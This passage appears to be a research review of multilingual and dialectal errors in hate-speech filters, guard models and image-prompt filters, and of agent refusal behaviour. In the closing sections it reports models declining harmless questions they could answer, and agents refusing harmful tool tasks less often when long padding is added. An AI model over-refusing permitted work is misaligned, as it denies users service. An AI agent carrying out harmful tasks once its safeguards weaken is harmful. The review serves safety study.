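In every language, the word list's miss rate on implicit hate was higher than its false-positive rate on harmless cases. By this measure it was mainly too lax, though less so in English. However, Sabadin and colleagues had removed very common words, such as "people", from the list. With those words restored, the English false-positive rate rose to 70.2% and the miss rate fell to 45.7%, which would make the list mainly too strict in English.

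### The toxicity classifier

The classifier, an open model, scores each case between 0 and 1 and flags it at 0.5 or above. It was mainly too strict in eight languages and mainly too lax in French, Polish and Arabic.

The detector could barely tell implicit hate from harmless look-alikes in any language (AUC 0.52 to 0.64). Its typical score for a harmless case varied much more between languages, and was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, that typical score largely determines whether the detector misses hate or flags harmless text in a given language.

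The signal detection formulas give a criterion of about −0.44 and a *d′* of about 0.5 for Portuguese, and about +0.16 and 0.1 for French. An operator could set a separate threshold for each language, but this would only make the two error rates equal. Assuming normal curves of equal spread, both would be about 40% in Portuguese and 48% in French.

Lack of training data does not explain the direction of the errors. The classifier was trained on fourteen languages, none of them Portuguese, Polish or Dutch, yet it was too strict in Portuguese, slightly too lax in Polish and about even in Dutch.

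### Two guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to check a chatbot's incoming requests, and often its answers, against a safety policy. The small guard model in this study is the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which its developers say covers 119 languages. It labels each request safe, controversial or unsafe, and Sabadin and colleagues counted a request as flagged only if the model labeled it unsafe.

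This model flagged 40% to 50% of harmless cases in every language except romanised Hindi. It flagged about two thirds of counter-speech. But it also missed 15.0% of hateful cases in English, 49.7% in Arabic and 72.1% in romanised Hindi. The model was therefore mainly too strict in English and mainly too lax in romanised Hindi.

The results depend heavily on which labels an operator blocks. If an operator also blocked cases labelled "controversial", the model would flag 78% to 85% of harmless cases in the ten other languages and 68% in romanised Hindi.

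PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model, was mainly too strict. It flagged more than half of the harmless cases in every language and missed less than 6% of implicit hate in nine of them. Arabic, where its ability to separate hateful from harmless text collapsed, as noted above, had the highest false-positive rate and, apart from romanised Hindi, the highest miss rate. The evidence that PolyGuard did worse in Arabic is stronger for misses, because its false-positive rates varied across languages no more than would be expected by chance.

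PolyGuard's developers had trained it on all eleven languages, including Arabic and Hindi. A larger version of Qwen3Guard did not help in these two languages either. In the other nine, both larger models separated the cases much better than the small one, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.65.

### What the coupling diagnostic can show

Sabadin and colleagues compute the Spearman correlation between a system's false-positive rate and its miss rate across the languages. They call a strong negative correlation *coupling*. The Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is −1 if the languages' order by false-positive rate is the exact reverse of their order by miss rate.

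| System | Correlation across eleven languages |
|---|---|
| Word list | −0.91 |
| Toxicity classifier | −0.73 |
| Small guard model | −0.23 |
| PolyGuard | +0.24 (+0.65 without romanised Hindi) |

Moving a detector's threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, so a strong negative correlation between the two rates across languages suggests that the languages differ mainly in a single setting, such as how many of their words are on a list or where their scores lie relative to the threshold. When romanised Hindi is excluded, PolyGuard's two error rates rise together across languages, which suggests that the languages differ mainly in how well PolyGuard separates hateful text from harmless text.

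A correlation near zero is harder to interpret, because differences in threshold and separation can cancel out. It does not show that a system understands what a message means. The small guard model's separation was poor in most languages and close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

Coupling also does not depend on how large the errors are. A very good detector could have a correlation of −1 if its false-positive rate rose from 1% to 2% across languages as its miss rate fell from 2% to 1%. And coupling does not prove that the errors reverse direction between languages. The word list has the strongest coupling of the four systems, but in these tests its miss rate was higher than its false-positive rate in all eleven languages.

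### Why romanised Hindi looks well treated

The word list and both guard models each flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed at least as much implicit hate in Hindi as in any other language. Comparing only false-positive rates would make all three appear to treat Hindi speakers best.

The HurtLex word list had a false-positive rate of 0.0% only because it matched nothing. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, Hindi's official script, and the test cases are in Latin letters. A false-positive rate of zero can therefore mean that a system cannot process the language at all.

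The guard models have a similar but less complete problem. PolyGuard flagged 56.7% of harmless cases and 60.0% of hateful ones, so its flags barely distinguished hateful messages from harmless ones. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of implicit hate in romanised Hindi, though it flagged 57.7% of harmless cases. The high miss rates therefore depend on the system and are not an unavoidable result of writing Hindi in Latin letters.

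### How much weight the results can bear

The test cases are short, artificial and repetitive. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so handling one template badly can raise a system's miss rate by about 5 percentage points. Because the cases are not translations of each other, some differences between languages may come from how the native speakers wrote them. HateCheck has also been public for years, so the models may have seen some of it in training, which would inflate their scores.

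Sabadin and colleagues used the guard models outside their intended task. They entered each statement as if a user had sent it to a chatbot, and the models applied a broad safety policy rather than a definition of hate speech. This may explain some of the over-flagging, but it is less likely to explain the differences between languages, since the same mismatch affected all of them.

Sabadin and colleagues compared each system's separation with the accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system fell reliably short of the annotators. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, but the French annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful. When Röttger and colleagues had language experts review the disagreements in their test suite, the experts attributed most of them to annotators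 not following the guidelines. The French results are weak evidence that a guard model can match a careful native speaker, whether the labels or the annotators were at fault.

The eleven-language study has three authors, all with roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. They argue that detectors should look at what a message does instead of which words it contains, which is the kind of approach Tuteliq works on. They disclosed this interest, tested none of the company's products and released their code and results. Their measured error rates are easier to check than their argument about how detectors should work, which they did not test.

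Earlier work by researchers with no connection to the company supports the main finding. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues trained a detector on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts and tested it in ten languages. It tended to flag too much in Hindi and Arabic and too little in Spanish and Polish. For example, it caught 76.9% of hateful statements with slurs in Arabic but 43.3% in Spanish. It correctly allowed 9.6% of Arabic counter-speech that referred to hate without quoting it, compared with about 64% in Spanish.

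This detector flagged Arabic speakers too often, while the word list hardly flagged them at all. An operator therefore cannot tell from the language alone, or from how much training data exists for it, whether a method will flag too much or too little.

### Both errors within English

Similar failures occur within a single language when the type of speech changes. In 2020, Röttger and colleagues tested SiftNinja, a commercial moderation model, and found that it caught none of the implicit derogation but wrongly flagged 81.5% of reclaimed slurs. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs.

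Newer models still misclassify reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. For the n-word, nearly every model agreed with the annotators less often than would be expected by chance. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs in the study. The annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the affected community, which a platform often cannot know.

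Chance and Chang also added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, another moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the change mostly made the model more lenient without helping it tell the two apart, although the larger drop for reclaimed uses may reflect a small improvement.

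The same kind of error can affect what a language model learns. Developers use filters to remove unwanted text before training, and guard models to block it later. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four such filters and three guard models on English sentences from the web that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guard models also flagged transgender mentions more often. Hatebase, a list of slurs, flagged cisgender mentions more often, at 5.7% compared with 3.5% for transgender ones.

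Stranisci and colleagues explain the Hatebase result by its lack of words relating to transgender people. But they calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one filter had flagged. If the list of sexual words flags many more transgender mentions, it adds more of them to the sample. That lowers the share Hatebase flags, even if Hatebase flags mentions of both groups at the same rate overall. The two lists may therefore not shift in opposite directions.

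All four filters also let through 2,948 sentences that one guard model, MD-Judge, flagged for problems of representation or toxicity.

To check for over-flagging, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. These shares probably overstate the usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

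### Evidence from deployed moderation

Outside researchers can rarely measure both errors on a real platform, because they cannot see everything it removes. The closest real-world parallel to the eleven-language results comes from Facebook and Instagram during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Their owner, Meta, commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, which had access to internal data.

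BSR (2022) found that Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, but left up more violating content in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had recently lost Hebrew-speaking moderators. As with the word list, better coverage of a language came with more wrongful removals but also more protection.

The parallel is imperfect. BSR found both errors in both languages, had no reliable figures for the amount of violating content, and warned that missed content is harder to measure than wrongful removals. Meta's legal obligations concerning designated terrorist organisations also increased its detection of Arabic content. Some errors may also have occurred because Arabic posts went to moderators who did not know the dialect. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 it has sent Arabic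 posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. It expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates. Meta also decided not to track how common hate speech against each protected group is.

On Twitter, the main problem was that most hate speech stayed online in every language. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, before the company changed hands. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The study detected no difference in removal rates between languages, but hateful tweets were too rare for it to detect small differences.

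Tonneau and colleagues also found that, in every language, a fully automatic system would have removed large amounts of harmless content or missed much of the hate. Still, the best detectors ranked about half of the hateful tweets among the top 3.2% of scores, far better than the toxicity classifier, which performed near chance at separating hateful from harmless cases on HateCheck. Much of the difference probably comes from the harmless cases, since most ordinary tweets look nothing like hate speech.

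Even this ranking is not good enough for automatic removal. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 290 in every 100,000. Removing the top 3.2% would take down 3,200 tweets and catch about 145 of those 290, so about one in every 22 removed tweets would be hateful.

Human moderators could review the highest-scoring tweets instead. In a simulation using Twitter's reported numbers of moderators, this substantially reduced users' exposure to hate in English, French and German but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. The detectors were weakest in non-European languages, which helps explain the result for Arabic. For Spanish and Portuguese, a more likely cause is the small number of moderators relative to the volume of tweets.

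## Image-prompt filters and English dialects: the same rewording pushes filters opposite ways

Companies that offer image generators often screen prompts before producing a picture. If a filter reacts to wording, a change of dialect can shift its errors, and two people who ask for the same picture can get different treatment. Kim and colleagues tested three filters on prompts in Standard American English and on rewrites of them in five other dialects. Two of the filters caught more of the toxic prompts when these were rewritten in African American English, and the third caught fewer.

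### Matched prompts in six dialects

The study starts from 4,616 prompts in Standard American English. Of these, 2,216 are toxic and come from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers pornography, violence, crime, disturbing scenes, copyright and politics. The other 2,400 are harmless. The language model GPT-5.4 produced them by expanding captions of everyday photographs into detailed image prompts.

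GPT-5.4 then rewrote every prompt in African American, Chicano, Colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, guided by a few examples of each dialect. This produced 23,080 rewrites, each paired with its original. Kim and colleagues dropped any prompt that the model refused to rewrite in even one dialect. Partly for this reason, the most graphic categories are small, with 80 prompts for explicit pornography compared with 200 for logos.

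To check that the rewrites kept the original meaning, they had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into Standard American English, then compared the results with the originals. A model that rated harmfulness on a five-point scale gave both versions the same rating in 94.9% of pairs, and another model judged that 98.5% of pairs had the same content.

This check is good at catching changes in what a prompt depicts, but it can miss changes in tone. One rewrite turned "exhausted" into "tired as hell", and another turned "dynamic jump trick" into "doing a sick jump trick and stuff". Back-translation can restore the neutral wording, so the pair would still match.

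No native speakers checked the rewrites. The rewriting method comes from *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which had native speakers rate a sample of 120 rewrites. Average scores for faithfulness, fluency and formality were at least 6.02 out of 7 in every dialect. But an older model wrote those rewrites, and the source texts were reading, maths, logic and coding tasks rather than image prompts.

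Because the prompts are paired, Kim and colleagues can use McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which a filter's decision changed. If dialect made no difference, about as many prompts would switch from allowed to flagged as the reverse. Among the 2,400 harmless prompts in Chicano English, one filter, NSFW-T, switched 676 more prompts to flagged than to allowed, a far larger gap than chance would produce.

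### Three filters, three responses

NSFW-T is an open text classifier that flags any prompt that scores above 0.5. Li's *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification* describes training it on 14,317 Reddit posts to find "inappropriate and unprofessional" text.

LatentGuard blocks a prompt if its embedding is close enough to that of any concept on a banned list, such as "murder". An embedding is the list of numbers that an image generator's text encoder uses to represent a text. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) trained the filter on contrasting examples such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed", so that the rest of the sentence would matter less.

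The third filter is OpenAI's Moderation API, a proprietary service that scores text for several kinds of harm.

Each table cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts the filter flagged, then the percentage of toxic prompts it missed.

| Dialect | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 / 28.4 | 3.8 / 62.7 | 0.2 / 70.0 |
| African American | 32.4 / 11.9 | 8.1 / 47.6 | 0.1 / 73.1 |
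| Chicano | 43.8 / 23.9 | 2.8 / 54.8 | 0.2 / 71.8 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3 / 25.9 | 8.6 / 58.1 | 0.3 / 71.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 / 30.6 | 1.3 / 65.4 | 0.2 / 70.2 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 / 26.8 | 6.5 / 58.3 | 0.2 / 74.6 |

NSFW-T flagged far more harmless prompts in African American and Chicano English than in Standard American English, but its false-positive rate was 7.5 percentage points lower in Jamaican English. Its miss rate was also slightly lower in Jamaican English, so it separated toxic from harmless prompts better there (a *d′* of about 2.0, compared with 1.6 in Standard American English).

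By these figures, NSFW-T also errs in opposite directions, since it is mainly too lax in Standard American English and mainly too strict in African American and Chicano English. But the Standard American result depends on which toxic prompts were used. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, about 85% of the logo prompts and 71% of the cartoon-character prompts that could produce an infringing image still did so with NSFW-T in place. If those shares hold here, logo and cartoon-character prompts account for about half of the filter's misses in Standard American English, and without them its two error rates there would be about equal. By the same estimate, excluding these prompts would still leave NSFW-T mainly too lax in Jamaican English and mainly too strict in Chicano English.

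LatentGuard caught more toxic prompts in every dialect except Indian English. Kim and colleagues call this gain in sensitivity over-flagging. In African American English, LatentGuard also flagged more harmless prompts, and its *d′* stayed at about 1.5, which is what a lower threshold would produce. In Chicano English, its detection rate rose by 7.9 points and it flagged no more harmless prompts, so it worked better. In Singaporean English, its detection rate rose by only 4.7 points while its false-positive rate more than doubled, and *d′* fell to about 1.2. In all six dialects, the toxic prompts it missed still far outnumbered the harmless ones it flagged.

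OpenAI's filter became laxer, detecting 4.6 percentage points less toxic content in Jamaican English and 3.1 points less in African American English, or about 102 and 69 fewer prompts out of 2,216. It flagged at most six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in any dialect, which is too few to show whether its threshold changed or its ability to tell toxic prompts from harmless ones did.

The filter's 70% miss rate in Standard American English makes it look worse than it is, because about 36% of the toxic prompts involve logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors. OpenAI lists categories for harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none for copyright or politics. The missing categories affect the overall miss rate more than they affect the change between dialects, because each rewrite has the same subject as its original.

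An operator cannot cancel these shifts by running two of the filters together. If either filter can block a prompt, the pair will block at least as many harmless Chicano English prompts as NSFW-T does alone.

### Dialect or unfamiliar text

A filter might react to dialect only because the text looks unusual. To test this, Kim and colleagues compared each dialect rewrite with a misspelled version of the original that was about equally unusual. They used embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space, and worked as follows:

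1. Measure how similar the embedding of the dialect rewrite is to that of the original. The average similarity for toxic prompts in African American English was 0.81, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.
2. Add random typos to the original by replacing, deleting or swapping letters.
3. Measure how similar the misspelled text is to the original. If it is still closer than the dialect rewrite, add more typos, and if it has moved too far, use fewer.
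4. Repeat until the two similarities differ by no more than 0.005, or until the search runs out of attempts.
5. Run the filter on the misspelled text, and average the results over five sets of random typos.

If unfamiliarity alone explained the shifts in the filter's decisions, typos and dialect would cause shifts of about the same size. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Filter and measure | Dialect | Shift from dialect | Shift from typos |
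|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless prompts flagged | Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 |
| NSFW-T, harmless prompts flagged | African American | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| NSFW-T, harmless prompts flagged | Jamaican | −7.5 | −0.1 |
| LatentGuard, toxic prompts caught | African American | +15.1 | −3.6 |
| LatentGuard, harmless prompts flagged | African American | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| LatentGuard, harmless prompts flagged | Jamaican | +2.7 | +5.2 |
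| OpenAI Moderation, toxic prompts caught | African American | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation, toxic prompts caught | Jamaican | −4.6 | −2.8 |

Typos left NSFW-T's false-positive rate almost unchanged, so unusual spelling cannot explain the large rises or the fall. In one example, a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in Standard American English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English.

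The other two filters, OpenAI's and LatentGuard, respond partly to unfamiliar text in general, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters respond only to dialect. Typos account for about 60% of the drop in OpenAI's detection rate in Jamaican English. Typos also raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate in every comparison, by 2.5 to 5.2 points, and in Jamaican English they raised it more than the dialect did. LatentGuard's extra false positives therefore seem to be mostly a reaction to unusual text.

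The typo control is less reliable for toxic prompts, because a typo can break the word that makes a prompt toxic. A prompt about a "grotesque, fleshy monster" scored 0.77 on NSFW-T, and a version with both adjectives misspelled scored 0.13. Detection rates fell in all the typo tests on toxic prompts, which makes the rises under dialect look larger by comparison.

The toxic Indian English rewrites were very close to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.97, so the small shifts there may only mean that the wording had barely changed. *EnDive* discarded more than half of its Indian English rewrites on several tasks for being nearly identical to the source, but Kim and colleagues did not remove such rewrites. The harmless rewrites are more informative because they show that the particular wording mattered, not just its distance from the original. Indian and Singaporean English had moved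 about equally far from the originals (similarity of 0.75 and 0.74), yet NSFW-T's false-positive rate rose by 0.1 points in Indian English and 5.7 in Singaporean English.

The typo control also cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of informality. Li trained NSFW-T to find unprofessional language, and many of the rewrites are more casual than their originals, with additions such as "and stuff". The study did not include casual rewrites in Standard American English, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from tone.

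### Where the effect enters the image pipeline

The type of image generator in this study turns the prompt into an embedding, then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embedding. Dialect could affect safety at either stage, so Kim and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, with and without added safeguards. They used the same starting noise for both prompts in a pair.

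Without safeguards, dialect hardly changed how harmful the images were. Two automatic classifiers scored the images, and no dialect shifted either average score by more than 1.9 points. On toxic prompts in Standard American English, the averages were 9.6 out of 100 for one classifier and 51.3 out of 500 for the other.

Zhang and colleagues found that NSFW-I, the classifier with the average of 9.6, detects little apart from pornography, so it is poorly suited to this purpose. With a third classifier, four of the dialects also made almost no difference, but the images from Jamaican English prompts scored as slightly less harmful, possibly because the generator drew those scenes less accurately. No humans checked the classifiers' decisions.

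The generator may still interpret dialect poorly even though the levels of harm are similar. *DialectGen* (2025) reports that another image generator, DALL-E Mini, misinterpreted "A man driving his whip", where "whip" means "car" in African American English.

Kim and colleagues then added two safeguards, one at a time. PromptGuard (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends several artificial "words" to every prompt, trained to steer the generator away from unsafe content. Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the prompt unchanged and pushes the image away from unsafe concepts while the generator removes noise from it.

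To estimate how often a safeguard spoiled harmless requests, the researchers counted cases where adding it lowered the image's similarity to the original Standard American English prompt by more than 0.1. PromptGuard caused such a drop for 20.2% of harmless prompts in Standard American English and for between 39.7% and 49.8% in the other dialects. Safe Latent Diffusion did so for 1.0% in Standard American English and below 1% in the others. A change in style or layout can also lower similarity, so not every drop is censorship. But PromptGuard's rate was higher in the other dialects than in Standard American English at every cut-off the researchers tried.

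They conclude from this that the problem arises where the system processes text. The contrast between the safeguards supports that conclusion, but the safeguards also differ greatly in strength. Among toxic pairs where both unprotected images were harmful, the broader of the two classifiers still rated 12% to 14% of the Standard American English images harmful with PromptGuard, and 61% to 66% with Safe Latent Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion may therefore seem fairer partly because it changes fewer images, which leaves less room for a difference between dialects.

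PromptGuard's errors also differ from those of the text filters. Its rate of spoiled images rose by 19.5 points in Indian English, which barely affected NSFW-T's false-positive rate. PromptGuard seems to react to any unfamiliar wording. Yuan and colleagues used only 200 harmless prompts in training, all written by a language model, so it may be poorly prepared for other ways of writing. The typo control could have tested this, but Kim and colleagues report its results only for the three text filters.

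Both safeguards became more protective on toxic prompts in Jamaican English. The share of images that stayed harmful fell from 14.4% to 5.5% with PromptGuard and from 66.4% to 54.1% with Safe Latent Diffusion. Kim and colleagues suggest the cause is the CLIP text encoder, which both safeguards rely on. If so, wording can still affect a safeguard that works on the image.

### Retraining with more dialect

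Kim and colleagues also trained new filters to test whether too little dialect in the training data could cause the problem. They used the same type of small language model as NSFW-T and trained it on their own prompts, keeping each prompt and all its rewrites in the same set, either training or test. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

Filters trained only on Standard American English had a mean accuracy of 95.0%, but their accuracy was 68.2% for the worst of the twelve groups (toxic and harmless prompts in each of six dialects). Almost all of the difference between dialects was in false positives. Training on equal amounts of all six dialects raised accuracy for the worst group to nearly 100%.

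When dialect prompts made up just 1% of the training data, or roughly 40 out of 4,150, the average difference in false-positive rates was only 0.1 points. The researchers therefore compared remedies at 0.5%, where the problem was still visible.

| Training method, with 0.5% dialect | Accuracy for the worst group | Average difference in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
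| Balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| GroupDRO | 91.5% | 2.9 points |

Balanced sampling draws equally from all twelve groups in each training step, so the few dialect examples come up more often. GroupDRO does the same and also gives extra weight to the groups on which the filter does worst. Balanced sampling accounted for most of GroupDRO's improvement, so a developer could probably use balanced sampling alone. But worst-group accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points, so even the gain over ordinary training could be due to chance.

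The experiment shows that a lack of dialect in training can make a filter too strict, but it doesn't show that this happened to NSFW-T. Li trained that filter on Reddit posts, which are often informal and may well include dialect. NSFW-T also caught many more toxic prompts in African American English, whereas the retrained filters' detection rates hardly differed between dialects.

Accuracy close to 100% also suggests that the test was easy. GPT-5.4 was prompted to write the harmless prompts as lists of keywords with photographic terms, while the toxic examples read more like ordinary sentences, so a filter could do well by recognising the style. Some dialect rewrites turn keywords into fuller phrases, which might be why the filters trained on Standard American English misclassified harmless prompts as toxic.

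### A partial replication in German and Arabic

OpenAI's filter also caught fewer toxic prompts in German and Arabic dialects. Detection fell from 31.9% in Standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, a drop of 7.7 points and larger than any in English. It fell from 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. The filter's false-positive rate did not change detectably in either language. Language models wrote these prompts too, and Kim and colleagues report no typo control for them, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar text.

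NSFW-T and LatentGuard work only in English, so the researchers could not test whether German or Arabic dialects also make some filters stricter. They could not test the filters of commercial image services such as Midjourney either, because those are proprietary.

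## Refusal training in agents: long contexts make some models refuse more and others less

Developers use separate filters to screen requests, but they also train the model itself to refuse. They typically collect harmful requests, pair them with refusals, and train the model to reply similarly. Reinforcement learning then rewards the responses that human raters or another model prefer. Developers also include harmless requests so the model does not learn to refuse everything.

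*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) points out that refusal training mainly shapes what a model writes. An agent also acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured commands to software that might search the web, send an email or change a file. The software returns a result, the model reads it and chooses the next step, and this repeats until the task is finished. A refusal therefore has to stop actions as well as text. The model may also have to decide whether to refuse with hundreds of thousands of tokens in its context (the text it can take into account at once), while most safety tests use short prompts.

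### Harmful tasks padded with irrelevant text

Hadeliya and colleagues padded harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark whose tasks need several tool calls and fall into categories such as fraud and disinformation. The tools are simulated, so no real harm occurs. The researchers chose the easiest version of its 44 tasks, which names the first tool and spells out the steps, so that models would not fail because of poor planning. They also ran harmless tasks for comparison.

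They lengthened the context with four kinds of padding: random tokens, unrelated fiction, encyclopedia articles and textbooks on related topics, and descriptions of other tasks that the agent was told to ignore. The padding came either before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it, like material that a user adds later. The refusal rates in the table are for harmful tasks followed by random tokens.

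| Model | Context limit (tokens) | Refusals without padding | Refusals with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | about 5% | about 40% at 200,000; lower again at 800,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | about 80% | about 40% or less at 200,000 |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | very high | no decrease up to 150,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | 10–20% in most categories | slightly lower up to 50,000, then a jump near the limit |

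Hadeliya and colleagues report a large fall in Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate, but their figures for the final rate differ. They give it as about 10% in the abstract, but describe it in the results as half the starting rate, which would be about 40%.

The change also depended on the type of harm. GPT-4.1-nano began to refuse tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities more often at around 50,000 tokens, earlier than it did for other categories.

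### Fewer refusals without more completed harm

Grok 4 Fast was less likely to refuse harmful tasks with 200,000 tokens of context, but it was also far less able to carry them out. Its score on harmful tasks had fallen sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero by 200,000.

GPT-4.1-nano also lost ability. Its score on harmless tasks halved, from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value. Extra refusals explain only part of the drop on harmful tasks. The share of these tasks that the model did not refuse fell from about 95% to about 60%, a factor of 0.63. If refused tasks scored zero and ability halved on the rest, the harmful-task score would fall to 0.5 × 0.63, or about 32% of its original value, which is close to the reported result. By this estimate, lost ability accounts for more of the drop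 than refusals do. The estimate is rough because refused tasks can earn partial credit and some of the harmless tasks may also have ended in refusals.

Placing the padding before the task slowed the loss of ability in both models. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that this placement keeps the instructions close to the point where the model acts on them. Putting random tokens after the task is therefore an unusually hard test. It is also unrealistic, because long contexts in real use are more likely to contain code, documents or tool results.

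The refusal counts themselves have several weaknesses:

- Hadeliya and colleagues think that something other than safety training may have triggered some of the extra refusals, and they question how useful the refusal rate is as a measure of safety.
- They reached the models through commercial services, which may apply safety filters of their own. A change in refusals may come partly from those filters.
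- GPT-4.1-nano judged which responses were refusals, except for GPT-5, where it missed refusals that offered a harmless alternative. The researchers used a stronger judge and a stricter prompt for GPT-5, so its rate is not strictly comparable with the others.
- Some refusals came only after the agent had already called a tool. These were a small share overall, but Grok 4 Fast's share grew with context length. A late refusal counts the same as an immediate one, even if the agent has already gathered information for the harmful task.

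All of the rates in the table are for harmful tasks, so they cannot show over-refusal.

### Harmless questions that models stop answering

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models part of an invented encyclopedia and asked about facts in it. Some questions contained a false premise, such as one that asked whether a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gave its width as 412,000. A model could correct the mistake, agree with it, or decline to answer for lack of information. The table shows how often each model declined.

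| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

Every model declined more often at its longest context than at its shortest, though the rise was uneven. Each length had only 20 different questions of this type, so a few hard ones could distort the result for that length. Eliav therefore repeated one fixed set of questions at every length, and the models still declined more often overall as length increased. They rarely agreed with the false premise, doing so at most 8.3% of the time in any condition.

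Declining to answer is reasonable if a model cannot find the fact, but that does not seem to explain most of Claude Haiku's non-answers. At 128,000 tokens, it answered about 73% of direct questions correctly, averaged over four ways of formatting the text, yet it declined 89.6% of false-premise questions. The two sets of questions asked about different facts, but such a large difference suggests that the model often declined when it could have found the answer.

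Eliav suggests that developers may have caused this by penalising confident wrong answers in training, but did not test the idea by comparing a model before and after that training. These non-answers differ from safety refusals because the questions were harmless, the models had no tools, and the stated reason was missing information. The results show that long contexts can make models too reluctant to answer, but GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals in AgentHarm may have had a different cause.

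### Agents are least safe at the start of a session

A long context can also consist of tasks that the agent has already completed. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested the effect of such contexts with 400 harmful requests in 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account and an email manager. Before each harmful request, the agent completed zero to twenty ordinary tasks with the same tools. A language model then judged whether the agent had done or tried to do something harmful.

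All seven open models were least safe when the harmful request came first. After twenty ordinary tasks, the share of harmful requests they handled safely rose by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B improved most, from 5.7% to 57.8%, and reached 38.8% after just one task. Instructing the models to put safety first made most of them safer at the start of a session, but six of the seven were still clearly less safe then than later on.

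To find the cause, Sun and colleagues changed parts of the earlier conversation. They started from a history of empty messages. Adding the ordinary requests raised safety by an average of 17 points, while adding only the agent's replies raised it by 8. They hypothesize that a series of ordinary tasks strengthens the model's sense of its role as an agent, which also strengthens the caution it learned for that role. The pattern varied between models. When random text replaced both requests and replies, Qwen3.5-9B improved more than after real tasks, while Qwen3-30B became slightly less safe.

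The researchers' safety score is limited because an agent that does nothing counts as safe. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with short agreeable sentences, Llama-3.1-8B's safety score rose to 92%, but its accuracy on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, dropped from 78.9% to 50.4%. The model had apparently learned from the altered history to answer in words instead of calling tools.

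Real completed tasks did not have this drawback. After twenty of them, accuracy on two tests of ordinary tool use hardly changed on average. The agents therefore did better on harmful requests without becoming less useful on ordinary ones, which a simple shift in the refusal threshold would not produce. But the two tests do not include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they could have missed some over-refusal.

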